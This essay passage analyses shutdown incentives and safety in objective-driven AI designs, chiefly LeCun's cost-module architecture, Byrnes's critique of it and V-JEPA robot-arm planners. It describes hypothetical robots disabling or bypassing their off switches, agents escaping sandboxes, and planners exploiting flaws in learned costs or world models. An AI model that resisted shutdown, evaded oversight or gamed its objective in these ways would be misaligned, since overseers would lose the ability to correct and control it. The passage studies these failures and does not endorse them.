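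Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They acknowledge that in their model the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, find out what the person wants and then decide for itself.

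Suppose the person in our example errs 5% of the time, so waiting is worth 0.845. If disabling the switch subtracts 0.02 from the robot's payoff and learning the truth from a medical file subtracts 0.01, doing both is worth $0.9-0.03=0.87$. This is more than waiting is worth, so the robot will bypass the person to serve them better.

### Staying in control during the errand

Byrnes's essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility* describes an extreme version of this problem, in which an AI kills its overseer and dissects the overseer's brain to learn exactly which future the overseer would have preferred. Byrnes doubts that preferences purely about future states can make an AI corrigible. A corrigible AI, in his sense, lets people shut it off, repairs its off switch if it breaks, and doesn't try to influence whether anyone uses it.

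He contrasts humans ultimately "wind[ing] up in control" with humans "remain[ing] in control". An AI could achieve the first by taking power now and giving it back much later. The coffee robot can do this on a small scale. Suppose there is a penalty of 5 if the switch isn't working at the end of the trip. The robot can avoid this penalty by disconnecting the switch for 0.02, delivering the coffee, and reconnecting the switch for another 0.02. The total of 0.04 is still less than 0.1.

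The engineer could instead charge 0.01 for every minute in which the switch doesn't work. If the trip takes ten minutes, disabling the switch throughout costs at least 0.12, so the robot leaves the switch alone. If the danger were concentrated in one minute, the robot could disconnect the switch for that minute at a total cost of 0.05. Like the charge for each year without readers, this charge needs only a cost on states, summed over time.

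Byrnes proposes scoring each plan on its results and on how well it fits the concept "the humans will remain in control", then choosing one that does well on both. One commenter objected that whether people can turn off an AI depends on what would happen if they wanted to. If the AI only prefers histories in which it turns off whenever someone presses the switch, it can satisfy that preference by making sure nobody presses it. Byrnes replied that the score could also penalize manipulation. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that a preference for the world to keep a certain property can carry over to successors, because the preference doesn't depend on which machine acts.

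Byrnes thinks no one yet knows how a machine would learn such a concept or what it would do in strange situations where the concept breaks down. He also accepts that an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control. Similarly, the coffee robot fails to deliver the coffee one time in ten if it leaves its switch alone.

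## LeCun's proposed architecture with a built-in cost module

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) is a position paper that combines mostly older ideas into a design for an agent driven by built-in objectives. The design has a place for the safeguard terms that LeCun and Russell had argued about three years earlier. Much of the paper is about how such an agent could learn to predict the world from video, but the vacuity objection mainly concerns a module that computes a single number, which LeCun calls energy, for how uncomfortable the agent is in a given state or would be in a predicted one.

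### The modules

In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) says that any ten-year-old can learn to clear the table after dinner, but no robot can do it.

The perception module turns camera images into an encoded state, which might include where the plates and people are. The world model fills in what the camera can't see and predicts how the state will change if the robot takes a given action. When the outcome is uncertain, for example because a child might run past, the model can make several predictions. The actor proposes sequences of actions and searches for a good one. A short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

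The cost module has two parts. An engineer hard-wires the intrinsic cost, which never learns. LeCun suggests terms for pain (such as excessive force or heat) and hunger (a low battery), and drives to stand up, explore new situations, seek human company and perceive joy in nearby people. The other part, the critic, is a trainable module that learns to predict what the intrinsic cost will be later. The total cost of a state is

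$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s),$$

where the $\mathrm{IC}_i$ are the intrinsic terms and the $\mathrm{TC}_j$ are the critic's trainable terms. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$.

### One planning cycle

In each cycle, the perception module encodes the current state. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states $s_1,\dots,s_T$ that would follow, and the cost module adds up their costs, $F=\sum_t C(s_t)$. The actor then looks for a sequence with a lower total cost. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that the actor can calculate how a small change to each action would change the total and adjust the actions accordingly. For choices that don't vary smoothly, such as turning left or right, it can use tree search. The robot carries out only the first action or first few actions, stores the states and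 costs in memory, and repeats the cycle.

Suppose the robot is taking a carving knife to the sink. The short route takes 2 minutes but passes a child, which counts as 1 unit of danger. The long route takes 5 minutes and avoids the child. If each unit of danger has a weight of 4 and each minute has a weight of 1, the short route has a cost of 6 and the long route has a cost of 5, so the robot takes the long route.

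LeCun calls this Mode-2 and notes that it is essentially model predictive control with a learned world model and a learned cost. In Mode-1, a policy network picks an action directly from the current state, without using the world model or the cost. LeCun proposes training this network to imitate Mode-2 plans, so that the robot can do familiar jobs quickly. The robot then resembles the regulator whose engineer solved for the gain in advance. If no children were around when the network was trained, the robot might carry the knife straight past a child, even though the planner would have gone around.

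### Guardrails as costs and as limits

The 2022 paper mentions safety guardrails only in passing. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that breaking a hard-coded behavioral constraint could count as an intrinsic cost. The 2024 lecture distinguishes the task objective, which measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal, from immutable guardrail objectives, which apply to every predicted state along the way. A guardrail that checks the off switch and has enough weight would keep the coffee robot from disconnecting the switch and reconnecting it before the end of the trip.

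LeCun describes objective-driven systems as controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", a phrase he also used in a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. On this view, a language model's good behavior depends on what it picked up in training, while an objective-driven system can only look for actions that achieve its task within its guardrails.

This is accurate for Mode-2, where nothing else selects the action, but not for Mode-1. And as long as the planner minimizes a sum, other terms can outweigh a guardrail. If guests are waiting and the configurator doubles the weight on time but leaves the danger term unchanged, the short way has a cost of $4+4=8$ and the long way has a cost of 10, so the robot carries the knife past the child.

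An engineer could prevent this by making the guardrail a limit, so that the planner rejects any plan whose predicted danger is too high, however much time it saves. But if every plan carries some risk, a limit of zero rules out all of them, so the engineer has to choose how much risk to accept. LeCun's lecture allows planning for either the average case or the worst case, but a robot that plans for the worst case might never pick up the knife. Like the penalty for touching the off switch, a limit also covers only what it measures, so a limit on how close blades come to people doesn't cover a pan of boiling water.

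### What the configurator leaves fixed

Unlike the corridor robot's cost, this robot's cost can vary, because the configurator can change the weights. But knowing the terms still rules out some behavior. Suppose there are two more routes to the sink. One passes the child and takes 6 minutes, so it is worse than the long way for any positive weights. The other keeps some distance from the child, with 0.6 units of danger, and takes 4 minutes. Neither of the original routes is both safer and faster than this one, but it can never have the lowest cost. An average of 60% the short way and 40% the long way has the same danger and takes only 3.2 minutes, so at least one of those two routes must cost less. Only the two original routes therefore remain possible before we know the weights.

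If the configurator could make weights negative, the route that takes 6 minutes and passes the child could also be optimal for a robot that gains from delay. LeCun recommends only simple changes to the weights of the intrinsic cost, because complex changes could make the basic drives, including guardrails, hard to control. This restriction also preserves some of the cost's predictive content. He would let the configurator adjust the critic more freely.

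We can't predict which of the two remaining routes the robot will take without knowing how the configurator chooses the weights. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

Commenters on the post *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* disagreed about whether such an agent maximizes utility. One argued that because the configurator changes the cost over time, someone could exploit the agent, and it could violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Another replied that the agent still calculates expected values at every moment, which by Turner's results is enough to make it seek power.

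Suppose the configurator favors clearing dishes when the battery is above half and charging when it is below. A robot with 51% charge sets off for the table, drops below half on the way, goes back to charge and sets off again. Each plan minimizes the cost that applies when it is made, but the robot never clears a plate. The first commenter is right that no fixed weighting of dishes and charge explains this well. The second is right that each plan is an optimization, but power-seeking doesn't follow from that alone, because Turner's theorems concern most goals and allow exceptions.

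The robot might also have a reason to block the change of weights at 50%, just as the coffee robot had a reason to prevent an update to its objective. LeCun suggests giving the agent a separate model of itself. If that model covers the robot's arms and wheels but not its configurator, the robot will keep turning back without planning to prevent the change of weights.

Subgoals can have a similar effect. In the lecture's example of a trip from New York University to Paris, the top level of a hierarchical planner minimizes the distance to Paris and sets reaching the airport as a subgoal. The level below then minimizes the distance to the airport. Reaching the airport, which is only a means for the top level, is the lower level's entire task, so the lower level will keep heading there after the flight is canceled until the top level makes a new plan.

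### A critic too large to read

To train the critic, LeCun would take a past state from memory, look up the intrinsic cost $\delta$ steps later, and adjust the critic to reduce the error

$$\big(\mathrm{IC}(s_{\tau+\delta})-\mathrm{TC}(s_\tau)\big)^2.$$

A critic that predicted these costs perfectly would mainly extend the planner's horizon, without adding a new kind of goal. With $\delta=1$, for example, the total $F$ includes the cost of most steps twice and the cost of one step beyond the end of the plan.

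This matters for instrumental convergence. A planner that looks two steps ahead gains nothing from a stockpile that only becomes useful at the tenth step. But if the robot has often run out of power far from its charger, its critic may learn to assign a high cost to being far away. The robot will then stay near the charger, even if its search never reaches the moment when the battery dies. Whether the critic also learns to assign a high cost to shutdown depends on what is in its memory. A robot records nothing while it is off, so the critic would have to learn about being off from states that the world model simulates.

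The critic is also a good test of Shah's assumption that an explicit utility function must be relatively simple. Suppose it has ten million parameters of 32 bits each, or 320 million bits. It would be far smaller than a table covering every history of the hundred-step robot, but no one could tell from reading the parameters which outcomes it scores as better.

If we freeze the critic, we can still use it to predict a lot. We can run a copy on states the robot has never encountered and, given the world model, the weights and the search, work out which plan the robot will choose. With Shah's $U$ for the twitching robot, we had to know the policy first. But we may have to run the critic to learn anything from it, whereas we could predict the corridor robot's moves from a one-line description of its cost. If the critic keeps learning, our predictions are reliable only until its next update, unless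 we also know what it will learn from.

LeCun also allows the critic to contain objectives inferred from watching experts. These objectives have the same ambiguities as those inferred by inverse reinforcement learning, and the fixed intrinsic cost can't be used to check them.

Shah's conclusion that explicit objectives usually lead to goal-directed behavior may well hold for a large critic too, because the planner steers toward whatever states the critic gives good scores. But the simplicity of the objective can't be the reason for that behavior, and the resulting goal may be one that nobody intended.

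Even the hard-wired part may be complicated. In the comments under his critique of LeCun's paper, Byrnes guesses that the human brain's counterpart to the intrinsic cost would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand. One line can detect a low battery, but detecting joy in a nearby person is harder. The obvious solution is to train a neural network to recognize joy and then freeze it inside the intrinsic cost, which would keep the cost immutable but make it complex.

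### A fixed formula with a changing input

The intrinsic cost takes an encoded state as its input, and training changes the encoder. Suppose the third number in the encoding represents a robot's battery charge, and the hunger term is 1 minus that number. After further training, the encoder might represent charge with the seventh number and use the third for the brightness of the room. The unchanged hunger term would then lead the robot to seek out bright rooms.

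After a commenter pointed out that the intrinsic cost probably receives encoded states instead of raw images, Byrnes said he didn't understand how an immutable module was supposed to work with an input whose meaning keeps changing. Another commenter answered that immutability is a matter of degree. Developers could make the encoder and the upper levels of the world model learn so slowly that the cost module and human overseers could keep up, perhaps with little change over any five-year period. That would preserve the predictions we make from the cost function, but it would give up much of the benefit of a machine that keeps learning about the world.

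Some terms have an easier solution. The engineer can have the machine predict the reading on its battery gauge, compute hunger from that prediction, and correct the prediction whenever it differs from the real reading. The same approach works for force and temperature. No gauge measures joy, so the drives meant to make the machine kind are the most exposed to a shifting encoding.

LeCun also notes that the stored states may contain information about the actions the agent has planned or taken. The cost could then depend on actions as well as their results. This would weaken any conclusion we draw from the cost being defined on states, as with the camera agent whose display showed its last choice. An engineer can avoid the problem by leaving that information out of the cost module's input.

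### Byrnes's critique

Byrnes's *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that hunger, pain and curiosity work against human control. If the machine expects people might not recharge it, might hurt it or might leave it with nothing new to do, it has a reason to gain control over its situation, for instance by manipulating them.

The three drives differ in whether they give the robot a reason to stay on. Suppose the hunger cost at the end of each hour is 1 minus the battery's charge, and the robot starts at 80%. If it works for three hours and loses 10 points an hour, the total is $0.3+0.4+0.5=1.2$. If someone instead switches it off for those three hours and the battery holds its charge, the total is 0.6. If the robot can fill its battery within the first hour and stay plugged in, the total is zero. Hunger therefore gives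 this robot a reason to secure a charger, as Byrnes says, but no reason to stay on once the battery is full. Pain could even favor being off, since a machine that is off feels none. Curiosity gives the clearest reason to stay on, if new situations lower the cost and a machine that is off never encounters any.

Byrnes considers the reply that engineers could just leave these drives out. He thinks curiosity may be essential for the machine to learn, and that useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives. He also doubts that treating the machine well would be enough, because people who lack kindness don't become kind when others are kind to them.

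Byrnes's other argument concerns the drives that are supposed to produce kindness. LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes reconstructs how they might work. In his version, people label video frames by how much joy, pain, praise and human company they show, and engineers train a network on the labels and freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. Byrnes argues that a machine could get an excellent score from this network by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin, so that they constantly thank it.

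Byrnes describes two ways such a machine could go wrong. The frozen network may wrongly score situations unlike its training examples, and the critic may wrongly score plans unlike anything the machine has experienced. The planner makes both problems worse because it searches for low costs, including ones that are low by mistake. In one example, the machine finds that a movie with certain strange textures gets a better score than real happy people, so it has a reason to stop anyone from turning the movie off.

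Commenters suggested several improvements. One was to train a network to predict video and then teach it to recognize people's feelings from a modest number of examples. Byrnes answered that this is standard practice and doesn't address the hard part. Another was to score outcomes by how people today would judge them if they were well informed and not being manipulated. The commenter who proposed this conceded that it could be hard to make a machine pursue this standard even if the machine understood it perfectly well.

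Another objection was that a machine could get around an immutable cost by arranging not to notice the harm it does. Whether this works depends on what the cost applies to. If it applies only to what the camera is expected to show, a robot can avoid the cost of a child being hurt in the next room by closing the door. Closing the door doesn't help if the cost applies to the robot's prediction that the child is hurt.

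In the comments, Byrnes separates two claims. The first is that LeCun's proposal as described "will almost definitely lead to AIs that want to kill us". The second is that nobody has come up with an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to expect otherwise. He agrees that the proposal could be made less bad. The second claim is much better supported. The first is hard to establish because LeCun describes the cost module only in outline, and the outcome depends on the weights, the horizon and what the world model can represent. But if the second claim is right, LeCun has not shown that the design is safe either, and Byrnes argues that researchers should solve this problem before developing the rest of the design.

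### Whether explicit plans are easier to interpret

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* is more optimistic about oversight. It argues that a machine that plans explicitly is much easier to interpret, because people can inspect the states it predicts and check for catastrophes before it acts. A powerful enough machine might learn to evade these checks, but according to the post, explicit planning should still give overseers a big advantage.

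One commenter objected that the world model would still be "a big old pile of vectors" that people might not understand. Another thought that interpretability would be extraordinarily hard in this design, though even harder in other designs. The post's author replied that each action at least has a clear causal explanation, namely that the machine predicted it would lead to a low-cost state.

We can get part of this explanation without decoding the vectors. If the machine logs each cost term for the plans it considers, we can see that it took the knife past the child because saving three minutes lowered the total cost by 6, while the added danger raised it by only 4. This works well when we know what the terms mean. If we can see only that one of the critic's terms was lower by 3, we know which part of the machine was responsible for the choice, but not why that term was lower.

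The advantage also depends on the modules doing the jobs their labels suggest. According to the post, if engineers train the whole system together, the world model or the configurator might learn policies of its own. LeCun's design allows information about the cost to flow back into perception and the world model during learning. If engineers trained the world model to lower the predicted cost, it might learn to predict that there is never a child in the way. They can avoid this by training the world model only to predict accurately.

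The post's author expects that, even with this structure, no one will be able to tell in advance whether the machine's intelligent behavior is safe, because simple drives interact with a complicated world model. The author therefore favors extensive testing, as with self-driving cars. A commenter called this view too pessimistic, since engineers choose the drives and the training environment. The knife example supports both views, because we could exclude two routes before knowing the weights, but only after we had been told how dangerous each route was and how long it took.

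### LeCun and AMI Labs in 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and Fortune (2025) reported that he would be its executive chairman. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that the company has raised $1.03 billion and that new preprints from LeCun's circle showed current world models to be brittle.

AMI Labs describes its goal as systems that predict the consequences of their actions and plan how to accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails". This wording suggests limits rather than penalties, but the company's home page has no example of a guardrail or explanation of how the planner would enforce one. In an article from Singapore's economic development agency, EDB, LeCun calls such systems "safer and, in a way, more controllable".

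LeCun has not become more worried about AI in general. AI agents recently broke into outside systems, including in the attack on Hugging Face. He called these incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the restricted environments that were supposed to contain the agents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul on October 12, he again said that the incidents mainly exposed weak protections, and that better architecture and safety engineering can control the risks, according to the Chinese financial news report *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (金融界, 2026).

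Byrnes has continued to argue the opposite. He called for a field of reward function design in December 2025, and in July 2026 he published a post titled "RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI".

LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". That is a reasonable defense of the agents, but doing exactly what it was asked is also what Russell feared from the coffee robot. A sandbox is a limit that engineers write in advance, and these sandboxes failed to contain the agents. LeCun's guardrails would have the advantage of being inside the planner, which would count a predicted violation against a plan instead of treating the barrier as another obstacle. But engineers would still have to write the guardrails in advance, and the planner would search for the lowest-cost plan they had failed to exclude.

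## A robot arm that plans toward a goal image

Meta has tested a much simpler system related to LeCun's design on real robots. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, V-JEPA 2-AC, which moves a robot arm to reproduce the scene in a photograph. Its cost function has a single term, which measures how much a predicted scene differs from the photograph, and includes no guardrails, drives or critic.

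### From camera image to action

An encoder with about a billion parameters divides each camera image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and describes each patch with 1,408 numbers, or about 360,000 per image. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the encodings of the hidden parts. Because it predicts encodings instead of pixels, the network can ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

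The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a second network, with about 300 million parameters, as the world model. It predicts the encoding of the next image from the current encoding, the gripper's position and an action. An action is seven numbers that describe changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The researchers trained the model on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public dataset of people operating a Franka robot arm by remote control. They used no labels for what the operator was trying to do or whether the attempt succeeded.

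To set a task, someone photographs the desired result. If $z_g$ is the encoding of that photograph and $\hat z_{k+T}$ is the predicted encoding $T$ steps from now, the cost of a plan is

$$\mathcal{E}(a_1,\dots,a_T)=\lVert \hat z_{k+T}(a_1,\dots,a_T)-z_g\rVert_1,$$

which adds up the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. The planner searches with the cross-entropy method. It draws random action sequences, keeps the ones with the lowest cost, and centers the next round of samples on those. After several rounds, the center of the samples becomes the plan. The arm carries out only the first action, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again.

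In a timed comparison, the planner looked one action ahead and drew 800 samples in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds per action on a single graphics card. With Cosmos, a video-generating model, the same search took four minutes per action with only 80 samples per round, and the arm never completed a pick-and-place task.

### Results on real arms

Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two labs that contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations. Each figure below averages ten trials in each lab.

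| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Reach while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Reach while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The pick-and-place results depended on giving the planner two photographs besides the final one, the first showing the gripper holding the object and the second showing the object near its destination. The planner switched from each photograph to the next after a fixed number of steps. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the same planner failed every pick-and-place trial when it had only the final photograph, but succeeded in 80% when one hand-made photograph of the grasp was added. The world model was therefore good enough for the task, and the failure came from planning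 straight toward the final photograph.

Suppose the goal image shows the arm and a cup at position 5 on a table, but the arm is at 3 and the cup is at 0. Let the cost be the arm's distance from 5 plus the cup's distance from 5, which is now $2+5=7$. A planner that looks one step ahead moves the arm to 4, because that lowers the cost to 6, while moving toward the cup would raise it to 8. The arm then reaches position 5 without the cup and stays there, at a cost of 5. To lower the cost further, the arm would have to go back five steps, pick up the cup and carry it three steps, so the planner would need to look at least eight steps ahead. If the goal image instead showed the arm holding the cup at 0, every step toward the cup would lower the cost.

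The system was also sensitive to camera position. The robot's base was often out of view, so the model had to infer from the image which way each command would move the arm. The researchers tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. Even then, in one reaching test where the correct movement was 10 cm, the cost was lowest for a movement of about 5 cm. Replanning makes such errors fairly harmless, because if the arm stops halfway, the system can plan the rest of the movement from there.

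### Successors

*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) improved the encoder, and *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) introduced much larger world models built on it. The largest has 8 billion parameters, and the training data include 6,692 hours of robot actions from 12 kinds of robot. On a real Franka arm, the planner had only a photograph of the final state as its goal. It planned five steps ahead, carried out two and replanned. It grasped the object in 67% of trials, lifted and held it in 50%, and completed pick-and-place in 27%. With a 22-million-parameter model, the rates were 30%, 2% and 17%. $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that follows written instructions, completed 53% of pick-and-place trials but none of the lifting trials.

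Zholus and colleagues also placed a kitchen appliance between a simulated arm and its goal. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters left the arm stuck on the wrong side, like the arm that reached position 5 without its cup. Larger models reliably steered the arm around the appliance only after the researchers trained them to predict ten steps in a row instead of two.

Other groups supply the missing intermediate goals automatically. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the upper level of the planner predicts subgoals from the final photograph. This planner placed the cup in 70% of trials and the box in 60%. In *PILOT* (2026), which used a different arm, a planner given a real photograph of the finished task completed none of its trials. With generated pictures of subgoals, it completed 55% while still planning two steps ahead.

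Changing what the cost compares also helps. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organizes its predictions around objects instead of image patches, and reports 86.1% success on a set of robot-arm tasks, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. *Grounded World Model* (2026) replaces the photograph with instructions such as "pick up the yellow object" and failed five of 60 real-robot trials, though it scored picking and placing separately. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026), a related system, learns its actions by imitation, so it has no written cost of this kind to examine.

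### What the cost predicts

As with the corridor robot, we can use the cost to predict behavior nobody has observed. The arm will move toward the pictured state, even from new starting positions and in new rooms. If someone swaps the photograph, we can update the prediction before the arm moves.

We can't predict the arm's route from the cost alone. A planner that looks several steps ahead gives the same cost to two routes with the same predicted ending, like the traveler scored only on the final city, even if one route knocks a glass off the table outside the camera's view. And if it plans too few steps ahead, as with the cup, the arm may get closer to the goal image without ever matching it.

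The formula is short, but its meaning depends on a billion learned parameters in the encoder. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that success at moving an object depends on its position and orientation, which the distance between encodings may not track. Zholus and colleagues designed a simulated pushing task in which the arm starts and finishes in the same pose and only an object has moved. Most of the starting scene therefore already matches the goal photograph, and the arm has to make the match worse before it can make it better. None of their models succeeded with less than about $10^{22}$ operations of training compute, roughly a hundred times what they needed to start learning simple arm movements.

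### An arm that waits forever

Replanning corrects many small errors, but it can also keep an agent from ever finishing. Suppose an arm is one step from its goal and plans three steps ahead. Its cost is 1 if it is not at the goal after those three steps, plus 0.1 for each step it spends at the goal, perhaps because holding the pose uses energy.

| Plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| Go, stay, stay | 0.3 |
| Wait, go, stay | 0.2 |
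| Wait, wait, go | 0.1 |
| Wait, wait, wait | 1 |

The best plan is "wait, wait, go", so the arm waits. It then replans from the same position with a new three-step window, and the best plan is again "wait, wait, go". Every plan is optimal, but the arm waits forever and never reaches the goal. After three steps, it has incurred the cost of 1 that its first plan would have avoided.

With a fixed deadline, the arm would plan "wait, go" with two steps left and "go" with one left, so it would arrive on time. A penalty of more than 0.1 for each step away from the goal would also work, because the best plan would then be to go immediately.

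Standard engineering cost functions can have the same problem. In the earlier system whose deviation doubles at every step without control, $x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t$, a planner that looks one step ahead and minimizes $u_t^2+x_{t+1}^2$ chooses $u_t=-x_t$, which leaves the deviation unchanged. It makes the same choice at every step, so the deviation never shrinks. A planner that minimized the same kind of cost over an unlimited future would push about 1.62 times as hard for the same deviation and remove 62% of it at each step.

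Engineers usually handle this with a terminal cost, an extra penalty on the last state in the window that represents all later costs. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes some condition of this kind as part of good design. For linear systems with quadratic costs and no constraints, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the right terminal cost makes a planner with any horizon choose the same action as one with an unlimited horizon. In our example, this means weighting $x_{t+1}^2$ by about 4.24 instead of 1. LeCun's critic could provide the terminal cost in a learned system if its predictions were good enough.

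In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) observed a real version of the waiting arm. They trained a network to produce plans of five blocks of actions, using a frozen world model to predict where each plan would lead. On a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the network succeeded in 88% of 50 trials when it carried out its whole plan before replanning. When it replanned after every block of actions, success fell to 52%, and allowing four times as many steps didn't help.

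The training objective had rewarded the network for being near the goal at the end of the fifth block. For a goal only one block away, a plan that arrived immediately and one that drifted in over all five blocks ended at the same predicted distance, 0.014, so the objective gave no reason to prefer the first. Bansal and colleagues called the result "horizon-reset procrastination". They found that the distance $D$ left after each round of replanning roughly followed

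$$D_{n+1}=0.579\,D_n+0.041,$$

which settles at $0.041/(1-0.579)\approx0.097$, apparently too far away to count as success. When they instead scored each plan at the moment the goal had occurred in the recorded data, success with frequent replanning rose to 94%. An ordinary cross-entropy search also did much worse when it replanned after every block, at 34% against 90%, but their diagnosis covered only the trained network.

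*Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) retells a story by the economist George Akerlof about a related problem. Someone has to mail a package and loses a little with each day of delay, but keeps putting it off until one of the last few days. That person has a fixed deadline and eventually mails the package, whereas the arm's deadline keeps moving later as time passes.

*Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) uses a simple investment problem to show that decisions made with a moving horizon are not always consistent over time. An agent that tried to fix this by taking tomorrow's decision into account would have to consider tomorrow's horizon, which lies one day further ahead, then the next day's, and so on. Its horizon would keep receding and would no longer limit how far ahead it had to plan.

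A planner with a written cost may therefore still be incoherent over time. At any one moment, the waiting arm has a complete and transitive ranking of its plans. But at the start it ranks them by where the arm will be at step 3, and one step later by where it will be at step 4. Unlike the robot that kept turning back from the dishes, this arm never changes the weights in its cost. An observer could reasonably conclude that the arm prefers to stay where it is, and could write a utility function with that preference. We know from the written cost that this is wrong, but to predict the waiting we also need to know the replanning rule.

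### Plans that work only in the model

The planner applies its cost to predicted states, so searching more plans also makes it more likely to find the model's mistakes. Suppose one plan in a thousand is bad but gets a lower cost than any good plan because the model predicts its outcome wrongly. A planner that samples ten plans at random has about a 1% chance of including such a plan. A planner that samples 9,000 will almost certainly include one and choose it.

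Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect by executing a planner's current plan after every round of its search. In Wall, one of their simulated tasks, an agent must go through a door between two rooms. With a world model called DINO-WM, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Across 13 combinations of model, task and search method, seven lost between 14% and 68% of their solved problems in this way, and the other six lost at most 8%.

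Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. The agent moved two units in the images for every unit in the recorded positions, so the model underestimated how far an action would move it. The search exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. After they corrected the positions and retrained the model, the success rate rose from 39% to 82%.

Usually nobody knows what the mistake is, and the model's predictions are little help in finding it. On Wall, the predicted cost separated failing plans from working ones barely better than chance. This makes sense, because the search had selected both for their low predicted cost.

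Several remedies that don't require corrected data helped. Keeping every action within the range of the training data raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%, and stopping the search at its best point raised it to 56%. Penalizing plans on which five models disagreed gave 61%. The most successful remedy, a "round-trip check", reached 76%. A small network estimates the total movement between two consecutive predicted states, and the check penalizes the plan if the planned actions add up to a different movement. This added at most 3.1% to the planning time.

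But the check didn't significantly help the six planners that rarely lost solved problems, and success for one of them fell from 67% to 52%. A planner whose actions are limited in size can still combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model predicts badly. On a task with a simulated arm and a cube, the limit didn't reduce the share of solved problems that the planner later lost. V-JEPA 2-AC relies on such a limit, restricting each movement to about 13 cm because its model was trained on few larger ones.

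*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) gives the same explanation for such failures and proposes two other safeguards. It adds a term that compares the predicted physical configuration with the desired one, and it adjusts the final actions to keep them within allowed limits.

Replanning can hide the problem. On Wall, where the standard procedure stops each search after ten rounds and lets the agent plan again, the planner succeeded in 88% of cases without the check and 89% with it. On the cube task, the check raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning.

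Byrnes worried that a planner would find situations that a learned cost scores too favorably. Here, a stronger search can make the results worse even when the cost is exactly what the engineer wanted. So it is risky to assume that more computing power will make a planner follow its written cost more closely in the real world.

### Shutdown and resources

V-JEPA 2-AC's cost function creates very little incentive to resist being switched off. One step of its model covers a quarter of a second of recorded motion, and the five steps of RoboJEPA's planner cover about one second. Unlike the coffee robot, the arm could take a shutdown into account only if its model predicted one within that time, and the model probably learned little about being off from short videos of a working arm. A stockpile wouldn't lower the cost function either, unless it improved the match with the photograph almost immediately.

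The arm could still appear to resist being switched off. Suppose the goal photograph shows an empty table, and a person reaches across it toward the off switch. The hand makes the scene differ from the photograph. If the model predicts that a push would move the hand out of view, pushing it has a lower cost than leaving it there. The planner would do the same if the hand were reaching for something else.

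Short planning windows are not a lasting safeguard, because researchers are working to get rid of them. Subgoals and terminal costs can both make a planner account for consequences beyond its window. The theorems about avoiding shutdown suggest that this matters. Thorstad notes that Turner and colleagues derived theirs for agents that maximize average reward, which puts all the weight on the long run. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers agents with goals drawn at random from those that fit their training, and finds that the share of goals that favor avoiding shutdown rises as the agent gives later rewards more weight. Neither result establishes what a planner with one particular goal image will do.

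Inconsistency over time might delay such behavior. If the best plan in every window were to disable the switch at the last step, a planner that carried out only the first action of each plan and then replanned would keep postponing it. But an engineer who fixed the arm's tendency to wait would also remove this protection.

No published experiment appears to have tested a planner with a learned world model for shutdown avoidance or resource gathering. Recent tests have focused on language models. For instance, *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small language model choose between "KEEP" and "STOP" in invented shutdown scenarios, and cautions that choosing "KEEP" doesn't show that the model has a motive to preserve itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the existing evidence would have to be much stronger to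 show that shutting AI systems down will be catastrophically difficult. We could infer little about the arm even from strong evidence about language models, because the arm chooses its actions in a completely different way.

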